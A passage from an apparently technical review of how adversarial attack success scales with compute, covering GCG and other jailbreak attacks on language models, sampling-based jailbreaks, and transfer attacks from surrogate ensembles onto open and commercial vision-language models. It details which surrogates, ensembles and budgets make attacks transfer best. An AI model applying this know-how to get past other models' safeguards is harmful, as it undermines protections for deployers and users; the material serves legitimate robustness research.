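| GCG | Pythia | More helpful conversation | −0.33 | 0.80 |
| GCG | Pythia | More harmless conversation | −0.24 | 0.18 |
| GCG | Pythia | Spam | −0.08 | 0.09 |
| GCG | Pythia | Matching passwords | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| GCG | Pythia | Longer word | +0.07 | 0.02 |
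| GCG | Qwen2.5 | Spam | −0.46 | 0.33 |
| GCG | Qwen2.5 | More harmless conversation | +0.11 | 0.04 |
| BEAST | Pythia | Spam | +0.14 | 0.25 |
| BEAST | Pythia | More harmless conversation | −0.09 | 0.06 |
| BEAST | Qwen2.5 | Spam | +0.25 | 0.32 |
| BEAST | Qwen2.5 | More harmless conversation | −0.24 | 0.47 |

Model size accounts for more than half of the variation in only two of the twelve cases, and the Qwen2.5 lines are based on just four or five models each. The full set of results is much more mixed than Gleave indicated in telling the audience that larger models have shallower slopes.

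The starting level is hard to predict too. On film reviews, ten steps of GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Results varied this way even though the Pythia models share a design and training data, which makes them about as similar as a surrogate and a target are likely to be.

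### A curve with a ceiling

Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, fitted a saturating exponential instead. They studied jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer a request it should refuse. They measured compute in FLOPs for four types of attack: optimisation, prompts refined using earlier attempts, selection among many samples, and genetic search. They fitted a curve to each attack's success score and used the curves to compare efficiency. Prompting attacks tended to get more success from the same compute than optimisation attacks.

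The choice between a log-odds law and a saturating exponential depends on what we assume about the requests the attack has not yet broken. If a share S of requests is breakable, and each unit of compute breaks the same fraction of the remaining breakable requests, success follows the saturating exponential exactly. If the requests differ widely in difficulty, the attack breaks the easy ones early and takes longer and longer to break the rest, so the curve levels off more gradually.

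Some types of request are easier to attack than others. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran found that attacks succeeded much more easily on misinformation than on other harms. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the compute needed for 50% success varied about fivefold between types of harm on one safety-trained model. An average over all requests therefore combines several success curves, and an apparent ceiling may only be the point where the easy requests ran out.

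FLOP counts can also make attacks that rely on work done beforehand look more efficient than they are. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) gives the extreme case of a look-up table of ready-made jailbreaks, which would count as a zero-FLOP attack. In the tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues, ready-made templates reached 50% success on Qwen2.5-7B after 23 TFLOPs (trillion FLOPs), compared with 400 for GCG. The 23 TFLOPs don't include any effort people put into inventing the templates.

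### Drawing more answers

A language model's output is partly random, so the same input can produce a refusal on one try and an unsafe answer on the next. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) studied the chance of getting at least one unsafe answer in k tries.

If the model answers a given input safely with probability P, then all k independent answers are safe with probability Pᵏ. The attack's failure rate over many inputs is the average of Pᵏ. For large k, they show that

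failure rate ≈ constant × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

The safest inputs determine μ. If P comes arbitrarily close to 1 for some of them, μ is zero and the failure rate falls only as a power of k. If the attack pushes P below some limit less than 1 for every input, μ is positive and the failure rate falls exponentially. The exponent ν is smaller when more inputs lie close to the safest end.

For example, if P is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of Pᵏ is 1/(k + 1). The attack then fails on 9.1% of inputs after 10 draws and on 1.0% after 100. If P is spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, the failure rate is 0.9ᵏ/(k + 1), which is 3.2% after 10 draws and about 3 in 10 million after 100.

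Halder and colleagues saw both patterns in models under attack. The failure rate followed a power law on GPT-Turbo-4.5, the stronger model, and fell much faster on the small Llama-3.2-3B.

The even spread between 0 and 1 also produces a log-odds law. Success after k draws is k/(k + 1), so the odds of success are exactly k, which gives a = 1 and b = 0. A straight log-odds line can therefore arise just because some inputs are harder than others. That may be what happens with the random-text baseline, whose tries are independent.

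The law for repeated draws, where each draw is another query to the target with the same input, does not cover optimisation steps. Each optimisation step changes the input and builds on the last, so the steps are not independent draws.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use a scaling law to relate attack success to the number of repeated attempts. Their software fits a curve to results from small budgets, predicts the success rate at 1,000 attempts, and estimates how many attempts a 95% success rate would take. Forecasting success for a longer optimisation run would require a different model.

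### The transfer test that levelled off at 15%

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured transfer between language models at several compute budgets. Their risk-compute curves show the share of requests on which an attack has succeeded within a given number of steps, plotted against the average FLOPs used per request. The FLOP count includes the attack, the model's reply, and the 8-billion-parameter judge model that labels each reply safe or unsafe. A run ends at its first success, so easy requests add little to the average.

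These are their results for GCG on HarmBench, a set of 200 harmful requests:

| Model tested | Success within ten steps (%) | Average compute to reach 50% (TFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, attacked directly | 99 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, attacked directly | 81 | 174 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, attacked directly | 73 | 400 |
| Qwen3-8B, attacked by transfer | 15 | Never reached |

In the transfer test, success rose over the first few steps and then levelled off. On JailbreakBench, a second set of 100 requests, it levelled off at 6%. The researchers conclude that this limit depends on the quality of the input and the robustness of the target, not on additional compute.

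The paper names Tulu3-8B-DPO as the surrogate in its description of this test, but Qwen2.5-0.5B in its results, tables and captions. The surrogate was almost certainly Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has a sixteenth of the target's parameters, because the test's compute is close to that of a direct attack on that model. Dividing the final success rate by the reported efficiency, in success per TFLOP, gives the average compute at the full budget. This is 31 TFLOPs for the transfer test, 39 for a direct attack on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 520 for a direct attack on Tulu3-8B-DPO. The last figure fits the 521 TFLOPs that the attack on Tulu3-8B-DPO needed to pass 50% success near the end of its run.

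Ten steps are too few to show that compute does not matter. Howe and colleagues ran the same attack for up to 128 steps, and targeted attacks on images often take 300. A slow rise can also look flat over such a short range. Suppose the odds of transfer grew as the number of steps to the power 0.3, and the transfer rate reached 15% at step 10. The rate at step 6 would have been 13.1%, a difference about as large as the reported 2-point margin of error. The same curve would reach 26% at 100 steps and 41% at 1,000.

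The stopping rule is a more serious problem, because each attack ends once it succeeds. By the tenth step, 99% of the direct attacks on Qwen2.5-0.5B had succeeded. If the transferred inputs came from those runs, a budget of 1,000 steps would have changed only the remaining 1% of them. The transfer curve would then have levelled off even if further optimisation could have improved every input. Average compute was no higher for the transfer test than for the surrogate's own runs, which fits this explanation.

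The paper's definition of risk also hides any decline in success at later steps, because it counts an attack as successful if it worked at any step within the budget. If the transfer curve uses the same definition, it still counts an input that worked on the target at step 4 but had stopped working by step 10. An attacker who cannot query the target has to commit to one version of the input, so their success rate could be lower than the curve shows.

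The ceiling for this pair of models may still be low. A better test would continue the attack for several hundred steps after the input first works on the surrogate, then try only the final version on the target.

### What would a law for transfer need?

The image results described earlier allow a rough check of whether the log-odds law holds for transfer. For the tuned BSR attack from ResNet-50, the success rates at 2 and 10 steps imply an exponent of 0.60, which predicts 95.3% success at 100 steps. The measured rate was 90.7%, so the attack failed about twice as often as predicted. Between 10 and 100 steps, the exponent was only 0.29.

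The attack by Jia and colleagues on commercial vision-language models also succeeded less often than predicted. Extrapolating from its results at 100 and 300 steps gives a success rate of 90.2% at 500 steps, but the measured rate was 84.5%. With only 100 pictures, chance could explain the gap. Admix's success rate fell after ten steps, which no positive exponent can produce. A saturating exponential would fit the flattening better, but it cannot decrease either.

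For attacks on images, the share of successes on the surrogate that carry over to the target changes with compute. After success on the surrogate has reached 100%, success on the target can keep rising or start to fall. A white-box law can predict success on the surrogate, but multiplying that prediction by a fixed share therefore won't reliably predict success on the target.

A white-box law also has no term for the relation between two models. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested more than 40 models and found it very hard to make image jailbreaks that transferred broadly. Transfer partly worked between models that started from identical weights when one had received more training or more data, but it failed between models trained in one stage and models trained in two. A law fitted on the surrogate alone would give the same prediction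 in both cases. More recent attacks on commercial models transfer much better, but the ones described earlier make a model misdescribe a picture rather than answer a harmful request.

*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) relates attack success to the capability gap between attacker and target across more than 500 pairs. Its attackers are language models that write prompts as a human tester would, so the gap may not predict how well a gradient-based attack transfers. Alignment between the source and target models' gradients is a more natural candidate for predicting transfer, but an attacker cannot measure it on a closed target and would have to estimate it from open models that resemble the target.

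With a white-box attack, a developer can fit a curve to short runs on a model and use it to predict longer runs on the same model. A transfer attacker has no results from the target to fit, so the curve's constants have to come from other models. A convincing test would fit the law on one group of targets and predict the complete curves for another, including any ceiling or decline, with the attack's settings retuned at every budget. Researchers have come closer to this test when varying the number of surrogates than when varying the number of steps.

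## How much does the choice of surrogate matter?

The choice of surrogate can matter more than the length of the attack. In one experiment, a better set of surrogates raised the average success rate from 23% to 71% without adding gradient passes per image. Attacking more surrogates together also helps, but it multiplies the compute needed for each image. The best surrogate depends on the target and the perturbation budget. This explains much of the disagreement about whether models hardened against attack make good surrogates.

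### Adding surrogates

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, collected 64 public image classifiers from 26 families and attacked randomly chosen ensembles of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. The attacks were targeted, with 40 steps and a budget of 8, and aimed at one of five classes, such as "cat" or "ship". The researchers tried the finished images on seven classifiers outside the ensemble and found that success followed

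success = α · log n + C

Each doubling of the ensemble size n therefore adds the same amount. If one doubling adds 8 points, going from 32 surrogates to 64 helps as much as going from 1 to 2, and the six doublings from 1 to 64 add 48 points. The slope α depends on the target, and targets with the same architecture had the same slope. The constant C also varies with the chosen class and the attack's settings.

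If the numbers of steps and views are fixed, the number of passes is proportional to n, so this law is the straight line in log compute among the four candidate curves above. Untargeted attacks reached 100% so quickly that Liu and colleagues had to cut the budget to 2 to see a trend.

The average squared error of the fits was between 0.0023 and 0.0040, depending on the class, so the typical miss was 5 or 6 percentage points. Chance alone would produce misses of about that size, since each success rate comes from only 100 images. The line fits as well as could be expected, but a slight curve might fit too. Liu and colleagues fitted all the ensemble sizes at once, so they did not test whether results from small ensembles could be used to predict those from large ones.

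Extra surrogates helped against defended targets, where extra steps had done little in Liang and Pun's tests. Liu and colleagues report improvements of more than 20% against adversarially trained models, 30% against DiffPure and 70% against a defence that removes noise from the image. All 64 surrogates were undefended classifiers.

The researchers then attacked the commercial vision-language models of 2024, using 12 versions of CLIP's image encoder as surrogates. At a budget of 16, 99% of GPT-4o's descriptions mentioned the chosen object when it was a cat, but only 52% did when it was a car. The average over the five classes was 86%, compared with 47% at a budget of 8.

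### Why should more surrogates help?

Let x* be the input with the lowest expected loss over a whole population of models, and x̂ the input with the lowest average loss over n surrogates. Liu and colleagues prove that if the surrogates are independent random draws from that population, then for large n

distance between x̂ and x* ∝ 1/√n

L(x̂) − L(x*) ∝ 1/n

Here L is the expected loss over the population. The first line holds because the average of n independent gradients has a random error proportional to 1/√n, which shifts the minimum by a proportional distance. The second follows because a smooth loss near its minimum rises with the square of the distance from it.

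The theorem does not imply the law for success rates. If the loss gap is 4 with one surrogate, successive doublings of the number of surrogates reduce it by 2, then 1, then 0.5, whereas the law gives every doubling an equal gain in success. Liu and colleagues caution that their models do not satisfy the theorem's assumption, because all of the models are public and trained on ImageNet. They treat the theorem as a sign that the attack converges and as having no direct connection to their measurements.

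The size of the constant is another reason for caution. For the usual classification loss, the estimated gap is D/(2n), where D is the number of input values and n is the number of surrogates. That is 1,176 for a 224 by 224 colour image and 64 surrogates, while a classifier that guesses evenly among 1,000 classes has a loss of 6.9. Reducing the estimate to 0.1 would take about 750,000 surrogates. The perturbation budget holds many pixel values at their limits, which should reduce the effective value of D, but the estimate doesn't account for this.

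Averaging over similar surrogates also reduces variance less than averaging over independent ones, because the variance formula for averaged views applies equally to averaged models. If the deviations of any two surrogates have a correlation of 0.1, then 64 surrogates reduce the variance only as much as nine independent ones would, and adding more can never reduce it further than ten independent ones would. This is a good reason to mix architectures.

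### When gradients cancel out

Adding surrogates can also make the attack harder to optimise. Liu and colleagues ran the momentum attack for ten steps on ensembles of 1 to 30 models and found that the averaged gradient shrank towards zero as the ensemble grew. They call this gradient conflict. If raising a pixel value increases one surrogate's loss and lowers another's at the same rate, the two gradients cancel and the attack can't tell which way to change that pixel, even though it has fooled neither model.

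If n gradients have equal lengths and every pair has a cosine similarity of c, their average has a relative length of

√( (1 + (n − 1)c) / n )

The average of 30 unrelated gradients (c = 0) is 0.18 times as long as each one, and with c = 0.1 it is 0.36 times as long.

The momentum attack rescales each gradient and then keeps only the signs, so a short gradient would not slow it by itself. The direction of the averaged gradient is a bigger problem. The formula also gives the cosine between the average and each surrogate's own gradient. With 30 unrelated gradients, a step along the average therefore makes only 18% as much first-order progress on each model as an equally long step along that model's own gradient.

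Some cancellation is useful, since it removes directions that work on only one model. It becomes harmful when too little shared direction remains for the optimiser to follow. The common weakness attack, CWA, looks for inputs that suit all the surrogates by minimising the average of

L_i(p_i) + ½ (x − p_i)ᵀ H_i (x − p_i)

For surrogate i, p_i is the local minimum of its loss nearest the current input x, and H_i is the curvature there. The second term is small if the loss is flat or if p_i is close to x, so the attack favours flat regions where the surrogates' minima are close together. Another method, SVRE, reduces the variance between the surrogates' gradients.

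Liu and colleagues found the straight-line trend with these optimisers. The momentum attack also improved as the ensemble grew, but it did worse, so gradient conflict reduces the benefit of extra surrogates without removing it. Their main experiments combined CWA with random changes to the image's frequencies. That combination succeeded 65% of the time against the transformer Swin-v2 with "car" as the chosen class, compared with 44% for CWA with momentum. The law's constants therefore depend on the attack as well as the set of models.

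### A few extra epochs of training

An attacker can also make better surrogates from a model they already have. In *LGV*, Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022) took a trained ResNet-50 and trained it for ten more epochs, or passes through the training data, at a constant learning rate of 0.05, half the original starting rate. At this rate, the weights leave the solution where training ended and keep moving around near it. Saving them four times per epoch produced 40 related models.

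The attack uses just one of the 40 at each step, in random order, so a 50-step attack still takes 50 passes. At a budget of 4, these were the untargeted success rates:

| Surrogate | ResNet-50 (%) | DenseNet-201 (%) | Inception v3 (%) | Mean of eight targets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.3 | 17.5 | 5.3 | 23.1 |
| Original model, attack with momentum | 53.0 | 22.0 | 7.3 | 28.3 |
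| Original model with random noise added to its weights | 60.6 | 22.9 | 6.6 | 31.4 |
| One model with the average weights of the 40 | 84.9 | 44.2 | 12.2 | 50.3 |
| The 40 LGV models, one per step | 95.4 | 69.3 | 25.3 | 70.9 |
| The 40 LGV models, with momentum and random resizing | 96.9 | 82.3 | 45.4 | 81.6 |

Most of the 40 models, when attacked alone, produce perturbations that transfer less well than those from the original model. Even together, the 40 models classify ordinary images less accurately than the original (70.8%, compared with 76.1%). Much of the benefit comes from changing the surrogate at every step, which keeps the perturbation from overfitting to one model.

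Flatness seems to contribute too. The largest curvature of the training loss, measured over the model's weights, was 558 for the original, 168 on average for the LGV models and 30 for the model made by averaging their weights. The averaged model had more than twice the original's mean success, even though it is a single surrogate. Gubri and colleagues suggest that the surrogate's loss surface is a shifted version of the target's, as in the earlier example of narrow and broad dips.

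The learning rate does not need careful tuning, since values from 0.01 to 0.1 worked reliably. But at a rate of 1, training became chaotic and success against ResNet-50 fell from 95% to 9%. The ten epochs amount to less than 7.7% of the original training, which took 130, and five worked nearly as well against most targets.

### Checkpoints from one training run

Checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights saved during training, can also serve as surrogates. Li, He and colleagues, in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model’s Training*, propose that a model first learns patterns that most models learn and later picks up details of its own training data. An attacker should therefore prefer checkpoints saved after the model has become useful but before it overfits.

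Their method measures overfitting by the gap between a checkpoint's accuracy on training data and on held-out data. It discards checkpoints whose held-out accuracy is less than 60% of the final model's and gives the others weights proportional to e^(−gap). It then keeps the highest-weighted checkpoints until they account for 98% of the total weight. The attack averages the gradients of all the chosen checkpoints at every step.

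On ImageNet, with the basic attack, ten steps and a budget of 16, Li and colleagues found these average success rates:

| Surrogates | Convolutional targets (%) | Transformer targets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Four finished models, two of each type | 52.4 | 37.6 |
| LGV models from ResNet-18 | 85.2 | 29.1 |
| LGV models from ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny | 71.8 | 28.8 |
| Checkpoints of ResNet-18 | 89.1 | 33.3 |
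| Checkpoints of ViT-Tiny | 40.7 | 45.9 |
| Checkpoints of ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny | 91.1 | 61.8 |

The comparison with four finished models favours the checkpoints, because each step may take about ten times as many passes when the top 40 checkpoints carry nearly all the weight. The comparison with LGV is more even, since Li and colleagues ran all 40 LGV models at every step. They note that this took 40 times as many passes as using one model per step but raised LGV's average success by only 3.3%.

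Adding surrogate models sometimes lowered the success rate. Adding the ViT-Tiny models to the LGV attack lowered success on convolutional targets by 13 points. Adding the most overfitted checkpoints also lowered success, even though each one added a gradient pass to every step.

LGV and the checkpoint method may work partly for the same reason. Li and colleagues trained at a learning rate of 0.1 for the first 30 epochs and then cut it tenfold. If most of the chosen checkpoints come from those early epochs, they were saved while the model's weights were changing quickly, much like LGV's. The results would also fit Li and colleagues' explanation, that early models know less about their own training data.

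### Good classifiers can be poor surrogates

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, trained the same architecture in different ways and compared the results as surrogates. CutMix pastes part of one training picture into another, which usually helps a model classify new images. SAM is a training method that looks for flat regions of the loss over the weights. Jacobian regularisation penalises a model whose outputs change quickly when its input changes. The table shows untargeted success with PGD, averaged over four targets, on CIFAR-10's small images and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet:

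| Surrogate's training | CIFAR-10, budget 4 (%) | ImageNette, budget 4 (%) | ImageNette, budget 8 (%) | ImageNette, budget 16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.2 | 11.3 | 27.1 | 59.1 |
| Strong CutMix | 13.1 | 5.2 | 7.9 | 16.6 |
| Adversarial | 57.0 | 16.6 | 58.1 | 97.1 |
| SAM and Jacobian regularisation | 81.0 | 33.0 | 77.3 | 96.8 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute these differences to the surrogate's smoothness (how little its gradient changes as the input moves) and the similarity between its gradient and the target's. CutMix makes the gradients much less similar, while SAM improves similarity and Jacobian regularisation improves smoothness. Across the surrogates they trained, the two properties together accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in success, depending on the target and budget.

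A good surrogate can make LGV unnecessary, or even harmful. On CIFAR-10, attacks crafted on a model trained with SAM succeeded 76.8% of the time against ResNet-50. When Zhang and colleagues applied LGV to that model, using ordinary training for the extra epochs, success fell to 70.8%, apparently because those epochs moved the weights away from a good region. Using SAM for those epochs instead raised success to 81.5%.

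### Do robust models make good surrogates?

Three studies seem to disagree about whether adversarially trained, or robust, models make good surrogates.

Zhang and colleagues found that a surrogate improves with a little adversarial training but gets worse with a lot. If training allows perturbations of length ε and the original image sits at a low point of the loss, the worst perturbation raises the loss by about ½σε², where σ is the largest curvature. The training therefore penalises curvature. In their measurements, small values of ε made the model much smoother, and larger values added little more. Gradient similarity kept falling as ε grew, so the harm eventually outweighed the benefit. Jiang and Chen's ResNet-50 models, described earlier, fit this account. Without resizing, success against Swin-B was highest at the weakest level of adversarial training and fell at each stronger level.

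Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found in *Defense That Attacks* that robust surrogates produced more effective attacks against every type of target. They adversarially trained 36 architectures, then used robust and ordinary versions of four small ones as surrogates to attack eight larger ones. Ordinary targets averaged 32.9% accuracy under attacks from ordinary surrogates and 26.6% under attacks from robust ones. The difference was much larger for robust targets, which averaged 48.1% against ordinary surrogates and 13.2% against robust ones.

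Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, found instead that attackers do best when the surrogate matches the target. They tested nine attacks on 181 models. These are the average increases in the targets' error rates, in percentage points, using ordinary surrogates and a robust surrogate of middling strength:

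| Images and budget | Target | Ordinary surrogates | Robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, budget 8 | Ordinary | 71.4 | 20.9 |
| CIFAR-10, budget 8 | Defended | 2.5 | 9.0 |
| ImageNet, budget 4 | Ordinary | 33.2 | 8.2 |
| ImageNet, budget 4 | Defended | 1.7 | 4.2 |

The studies agree that attacks on defended targets work better from robust surrogates than from ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, Fenaux and colleagues found that the strongest attack from an ordinary surrogate raised the error rate of defended models by 4.6 points, while the strongest from a robust surrogate raised it by 17.2 points. Zhang and colleagues saw the same effect in a smaller test, where changing from an ordinary surrogate to an adversarially trained one raised the success rate against a strongly trained target from 22.5% to 69.6%. A robustness test that uses only ordinary surrogates can therefore make a defence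 look much better than it is.

The disagreement is about ordinary targets, and the perturbation sizes probably explain most of it. Awad and colleagues trained their surrogates to resist changes of 2 and attacked with a budget of 16. Fenaux and colleagues took their robust models from RobustBench, a public collection that tests models at 4 on ImageNet and 8 on CIFAR-10, and attacked with those same budgets. Their surrogates were therefore built to resist about as large a change as the attacker could make, and an attack that rarely fools its own surrogate is unlikely to fool other models.

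Zhang and colleagues' results support this explanation. On ImageNette, adversarial training improved the surrogate by 5 points at a budget of 4, by 31 points at 8, and by 38 points at 16. They also found that the best strength of adversarial training changes with the attack's budget.

When Fenaux and colleagues applied LGV to their most robust CIFAR-10 surrogate, it raised the error rate of ordinary targets by 89.5 points, while no other attack from that surrogate raised it by more than 27. They suggest that LGV's extra epochs of ordinary training undo the surrogate's robustness. If so, the surrogate's architecture and original data did not limit the other attacks.

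Fenaux and colleagues also report that a surrogate's degree of robustness does not predict how well its attacks transfer, but they tested only ten robust CIFAR-10 models, ranging from the least to the most robust, and only against other defended models. The correlations between robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 across the nine attacks. With ten models, a correlation must be above about 0.63 or below about −0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily miss a moderate relationship. It would also miss the pattern that Zhang and colleagues describe, in which transfer rises and then falls as robustness increases. Because all ten surrogates were robust, the result does not conflict with the finding that robust surrogates differ from ordinary ones.

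### Costs paid once and costs paid for every image

Better surrogates and larger ensembles put the cost in different places:

| Change to the surrogate | Cost paid once | Passes for each image |
|---|---|---|
| 64 public classifiers instead of one | Downloads | 64 times as many |
| LGV, one model per step | Ten epochs of training | Unchanged |
| LGV, all 40 models at every step | Ten epochs of training | 40 times as many |
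| Checkpoints, all at every step | A full training run, unless the checkpoints are public | One per checkpoint at every step |
| A robust model instead of an ordinary one | A download, or a full run of adversarial training | Unchanged |

LGV's ten epochs take less compute than the original training but more than a single attack. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so ten epochs take 12.8 million training passes. By the FLOP rules given at the start, a training pass takes 1.5 times as much compute as an attack pass. The total equals about 19 million attack passes, enough for 50-step attacks on 384,000 images.

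A 64-model ensemble needs no training, but with 40 steps and one view per step it adds 2,520 passes per image. If all the models are about the same size, LGV takes less total compute after about 7,600 images. A researcher who tests a defence on 100 images would therefore use far less compute with the ensemble, while LGV would take far less for an attacker who plans to alter a million. The attacker may not need to do the training at all, since Gubri and colleagues and Awad and colleagues have both published their models.

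## For the same computation, is a better surrogate worth more than a longer attack?

It depends on how much compute the better surrogates need. In one study of vision-language models, going from three surrogates to five raised success more than doubling the number of steps did, but it also made each step use almost 16 times as much compute. With the same total compute, a longer attack using the original three surrogates would probably have done about as well. A surrogate upgrade that adds little compute per step looks much more worthwhile. The attack's objective, meaning what it tries to match on the surrogates, can matter more than either the choice of surrogates or the number of steps.

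### Five surrogates or twice as many steps?

In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested PRAF-Attack, the coarse-to-fine attack described earlier, on six open vision-language models. They used three surrogates: two versions of CLIP, plus DINOv2, an image encoder that learns from pictures without captions. On 1,000 image pairs, the attack succeeded 61.6% of the time after 300 steps and 66.8% after 600. With a stronger set of five surrogates, it succeeded 72.6% of the time after 300 steps.

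They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs from other ImageNet classes and 1,000 from ObjectNet, a separate collection of photographs. These are the success rates over all 3,000 pairs:

| Target | Three surrogates, 300 steps (%) | Three surrogates, 600 steps (%) | Five surrogates, 300 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 59.9 | 66.5 | 72.9 |
| GLM-4.6V Flash | 56.2 | 63.5 | 65.4 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 56.7 | 63.6 | 71.6 |
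| Kimi-VL A3B | 52.8 | 57.2 | 61.5 |
| Phi-4 15B | 38.5 | 45.2 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 62.6 | 70.0 | 73.5 |
| Mean | 54.4 | 61.0 | 65.3 |

Five surrogates beat the 600-step run on every target. The lead was largest on InternVL3.5, at 8 points, perhaps because one of the five surrogates is the image encoder of a related model, InternVL3-1B. On Phi-4 and GLM-4.6V, the lead was less than 2 points.

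### What the larger encoders cost

Counting passes understates how much compute is added by going from three surrogates to five. Shahgir and colleagues put the compute at 57.0 TFLOPs per picture with three surrogates and 893.3 with five, which is 15.7 times as much. If each surrogate makes one pass per step, 300 steps take 900 passes with three surrogates and 1,500 with five, an increase of only two thirds.

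The difference comes from two large encoders. The table estimates the compute for one forward pass through each encoder, using the transformer FLOP rule given earlier and assuming the encoder's usual image size.

| Encoder | Parameters (millions) | Tokens per picture | Estimated GFLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 88 | 50 | 9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 86 | 197 | 34 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 86 | 257 | 44 |
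| CLIP ViT-g/14 | 1,010 | 257 | 520 |
| InternVL3-1B's image encoder | 300 | 1,025 | 620 |

The three-surrogate set contains only the small encoders in the first three rows, which total 87 GFLOPs, close to the 90 that Shahgir and colleagues report. All five encoders total about 1,230 GFLOPs, 14 times as much. The rule leaves out the computation for comparing tokens with one another, which is greatest for the encoder with 1,025 tokens, so it makes sense that the reported ratio is somewhat higher.

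### The comparison at equal compute

The 893 TFLOPs that pay for 300 steps with five surrogates would pay for about 4,700 steps with three. The three-surrogate runs stopped at 600, so the comparison depends on how the curve continues. Here are three possibilities:

| Attack at about 893 TFLOPs per picture | First 1,000 pairs (%) | All 3,000 pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Five surrogates, 300 steps (measured) | 72.6 | 65.3 |
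| Three surrogates, if the log-odds law holds | 80 | 78 |
| Three surrogates, if each doubling of steps adds half as much as the last | 71 | 67 |
| Three surrogates, if success stops rising at 600 steps | 66.8 | 61.0 |

The log-odds forecast is probably too high, because the transfer results checked earlier fell below what that law predicts. Assuming no gains after 600 steps looks too pessimistic, because the last doubling added 5.2 points on the first 1,000 pairs and 6.6 over all 3,000. The middle forecast puts a better surrogate and a longer attack within 2 points of each other, and which one leads differs between the two sets of pictures. Most of the better surrogates' apparent advantage therefore seems to come from the extra compute.

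Smaller budgets probably favour the three low-compute surrogates. Their 600-step run used 114 TFLOPs, which is enough for only 38 steps with five surrogates. In Jia and colleagues' attack on commercial models, which also used five surrogates, success was 16 points lower at 100 steps than at 300. A similar drop here would leave the five-surrogate attack at about 57% after 100 steps, which would already take 298 TFLOPs. The comparison is rough because the attacks and targets differ, but the gap is wide.

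### A cheaper surrogate upgrade

The result changes if the attacker is already running a large encoder. Wang and colleagues, who devised PRAF-Attack, reran three older attacks with the five surrogates that PRAF-Attack uses. Two of these, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, normally use three versions of CLIP, including the billion-parameter ViT-g/14. By the estimates above, moving to all five multiplies the encoder compute by only about 2.2. Averaged over six open models, the success rates were:

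| Attack | Usual surrogates | Success with usual set (%) | Success with all five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 3 | 56.3 | 68.1 |
| FOA-Attack | 3 | 60.4 | 72.5 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 4 | 74.4 | 78.7 |
| PRAF-Attack | 5 | – | 87.7 |

M-Attack gained 11.8 points for slightly more than one doubling of compute, or about 10 points per doubling. In Shahgir and colleagues' experiment, going from three surrogates to five added 11.0 points for almost four doublings, or less than 3 points per doubling, while doubling the steps added 5 or 6 points. These rates are only a guide because they come from different attacks and targets, but they suggest that an attacker should check how much compute an added encoder requires before deciding how to use additional compute.

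The new surrogates helped most on InternVL3-78B, where M-Attack rose by 23 points. M-Attack's smallest gain, 7.5 points, was on InternVL3.5-14B, which belongs to the same family, so a shared family does not fully explain the gains.

### A better objective can beat both

With the same surrogates, the attacks in that table still differ by almost 20 points because they match the altered picture to the target picture in different ways. M-Attack compares only the surrogates' final outputs, while PRAF-Attack also compares intermediate layers and ignores the parts of the pictures that match worst.

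Shahgir and colleagues found an even sharper contrast when they compared cost as well as success. All the attacks below ran for 300 steps with the same three small surrogates:

| Attack | TFLOPs per picture | Mean success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MPCAttack | 56.1 | 48.5 |
| PRAF-Attack | 57.0 | 61.6 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 1,366 | 50.5 |

M-Attack-V2 used 24 times as much compute as PRAF-Attack, and its success rate was 11 points lower. It used so much compute because it processes ten crops per step. For each crop, it runs the surrogates forward and backward on the altered picture and forward on three target pictures, which is equivalent to five forward computations, or 50 per step for all ten crops. At 0.090 TFLOPs per forward computation, 300 steps take 1,350 TFLOPs, close to the reported figure.

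The extra crops helped M-Attack-V2 in the tests described earlier, but averaging over them cannot fix an objective that transfers less well.

Running time grows less than FLOPs when the crops run in parallel. Zhao and colleagues timed M-Attack-V2 with two crops and two extra target images at 24.1 seconds per image, compared with 22.0 for M-Attack. By their compute formula, this configuration needs more than three times the compute of M-Attack on the same surrogates.

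### Fewer crops or fewer surrogates?

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, cut both crops and surrogates in one attack, O-Attack. It compares the pictures in several late layers of each surrogate, randomly switches off parts of the surrogates as it runs, and favours changes that work about equally well across crops and surrogates. The researchers tested it on six commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. With three CLIP surrogates and 300 steps, they found:

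| Crops per step | Passes | Seconds per picture | Mean success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,700 | 86 | 71.7 |
| 5 | 4,500 | 145 | 75.2 |
| 8 | 7,200 | 210 | 77.3 |
| 10 | 9,000 | 245 | 81.4 |

Using three crops instead of ten cut the running time by 65% but lost 9.7 points. The running time grew almost in proportion to the number of crops, unlike in Zhao and colleagues' test with two crops.

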